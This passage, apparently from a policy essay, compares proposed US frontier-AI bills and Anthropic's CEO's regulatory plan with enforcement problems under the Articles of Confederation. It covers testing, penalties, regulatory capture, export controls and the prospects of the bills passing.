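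Federalists replied that a requisition would delay money in a war, and that federal collectors would arrive just after a state legislature had told its citizens not to pay. The larger difficulty was passing any amendment at all, since the impost had already failed twice under the unanimity rule. The Anti-Federalists had a good case that a smaller change would have worked, but a much weaker case that all thirteen states would have accepted it.

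### What the AI proposals would do

Supporters of AI regulation do not need a new constitution, only a statute that gives someone the power to inspect developers and penalise them.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces it to a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The July version consisted mostly of risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and other assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it also aimed to replace a patchwork of state laws with uniform national rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the bill, and the new version would leave stronger state laws in force. The original Republican sponsor,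 Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised bill.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), written in September, Schiff proposed requiring every company to accept independent monitors, who would evaluate and report risks. His December bill would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

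Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge the SAFE AI Act the toughest of the three. It is still a discussion draft, from two Democrats and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to outsiders. CAISI, the federal testing body, could limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities and require human oversight of the developer's research.

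Amodei's plan of 30 November is an outline of principles. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he wants a law because a single company that defects can endanger the public, even if all the others are careful. Under the plan, developers would have to assess each new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could stop both releases and internal training.

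| What an enforcer needs | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that binds the developer | No binding federal safety standards | No release without approval | Federal safety standards and possible limits on the pace of development | Compulsory testing, a waiting period and limits on pace |
| Independent information | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies | Outside testers and embedded evaluators |
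| A penalty or power to stop | Government can block dangerous models | Government can refuse approval | Civil penalties, liability, and orders to stop | Government can block release, training or internal use |
| Someone to decide | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce secretary and CAISI | Government, under a defined procedure |

### Which proposals supply an enforcer?

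The MONITOR Act and the SAFE draft would both supply an enforcer, because each combines independent information with a rule and a way to stop a company that breaks it. Amodei's plan would too if Congress enacted it, though his outline doesn't specify the penalty for ignoring an order. The voluntary version, in which Anthropic invites evaluators inside, supplies only information.

The revised FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a dangerous model. Congress under the Articles had no comparable power over a state. But the Act would not set binding standards, so the regulator would have to decide in each case what counted as too dangerous, and a developer could dispute its judgement. In ordinary cases, the public would mostly get audits and reports. In a letter of 16 September to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that transparency will "continue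 to fall short" without binding government standards.

Hamilton's point about inaction suggests another difference between the bills. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer has to wait if the regulator does nothing. Under a law that merely allows the government to block a model, the developer can go ahead if officials are slow, short of staff or reluctant to offend a powerful company. A licence is therefore harder to evade, but an overworked agency could delay safe models.

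The size of the penalty also matters. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that the draft Great American AI Act allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Suppose a developer saves $50 million by skipping a safety test, as in the six-developer example. California's maximum fine for a single violation would be $1 million, or 2 percent of the savings, while the draft act's maximum daily fine would exceed the savings after 50 days. But a company can release a model in one day, so the total fine would depend on whether a court treated the violation as continuing after the release.

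All of these proposals also need reliable tests. A customs officer in 1789 could weigh a barrel of sugar and work out the duty, but the Institute for Security and Technology warned in June that OpenAI's plan for federal rules relied on evaluations and audits whose methods "do not yet exist". That criticism probably applies to the bills too, since an evaluator with extensive access inside a company may still be unable to tell how dangerous a model is.

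### Regulatory capture

Some critics want regulation but do not trust the companies asking for it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump foolish for rejecting regulation but objects to letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down. A company in the lead may benefit from rules that make it harder for competitors to catch up.

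Anthropic gave these critics some evidence in October, when Politico published a draft bill the company had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put older proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out newer ideas the company was still working on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unconvinced, arguing that a company shows lawmakers what it is asking for when it circulates a bill.

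Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, though Amodei asks for far more in his November plan than Hashim's account of the draft suggests. The episode is a good reason to keep developers from writing the law, but a weaker reason to have no law, since the SAFE draft contains powers that a company protecting itself would be unlikely to choose. Many holders of the national debt also stood to gain from the Constitution in 1787, but that did not make federal courts a bad idea.

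### Competition with China

American developers might fall behind Chinese ones if they had to wait for tests and approvals. A federal law would reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution, because every American company would face the same delay, but it would not slow a company that trains and sells its models only in China.

Amodei shares the concern and rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on chips, an end to Chinese access to foreign data centres, and better protection against theft. If these measures preserve a lead of several months, American companies can use some of that time to work on safety.

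How well this works depends on whether the government can enforce the controls. Hashim and colleagues report that in the first week of December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it. If chips are getting through, Congress has less time than Amodei assumes, and a stronger reason to fix the controls before it sets long waiting periods.

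### Too much federal power?

A government that can block any new model could use that power to punish a company it dislikes or reward one it favours. Anti-Federalists had a similar worry about replacing a government that had too few powers with a distant one that had broad powers. Their fear seems reasonable for AI, because few outsiders could tell whether a secret finding about a model's dangers was honest.

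Amodei proposes a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Federal courts can usually review an agency's final decision, so a company could challenge one, though it might lose months waiting. Officials would be involved in these decisions even without a new law. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect putting the Trump administration's current approach to releases into law. A statute could limit how officials use the influence they already have.

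The three bills also differ from the Constitution in that they would leave stronger state AI laws in place, whereas the Supremacy Clause overrode state laws that broke the union's promises. The SAFE draft's sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). California could therefore keep fining developers even if a federal regulator became too friendly with them. But developers would have to satisfy several authorities at once, the burden the original FRONTIER Act was meant to reduce.

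### Can any of them pass in time?

Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of the new rules would not apply until the middle of 2028. The first federal import duties took longer, coming nearly two years after the Constitution was signed. That delay did not make import duties obsolete, but a rule written for today's AI models might be obsolete by the time it applied.

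Any bill Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects the administration to veto whatever they pass. Amodei's plan has found little support on the right so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

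If every member voted, 34 senators or 146 representatives could sustain a veto. That is a high barrier for supporters of a law, but far lower than the one Congress faced in 1786, when a single state legislature could block a federal tax.
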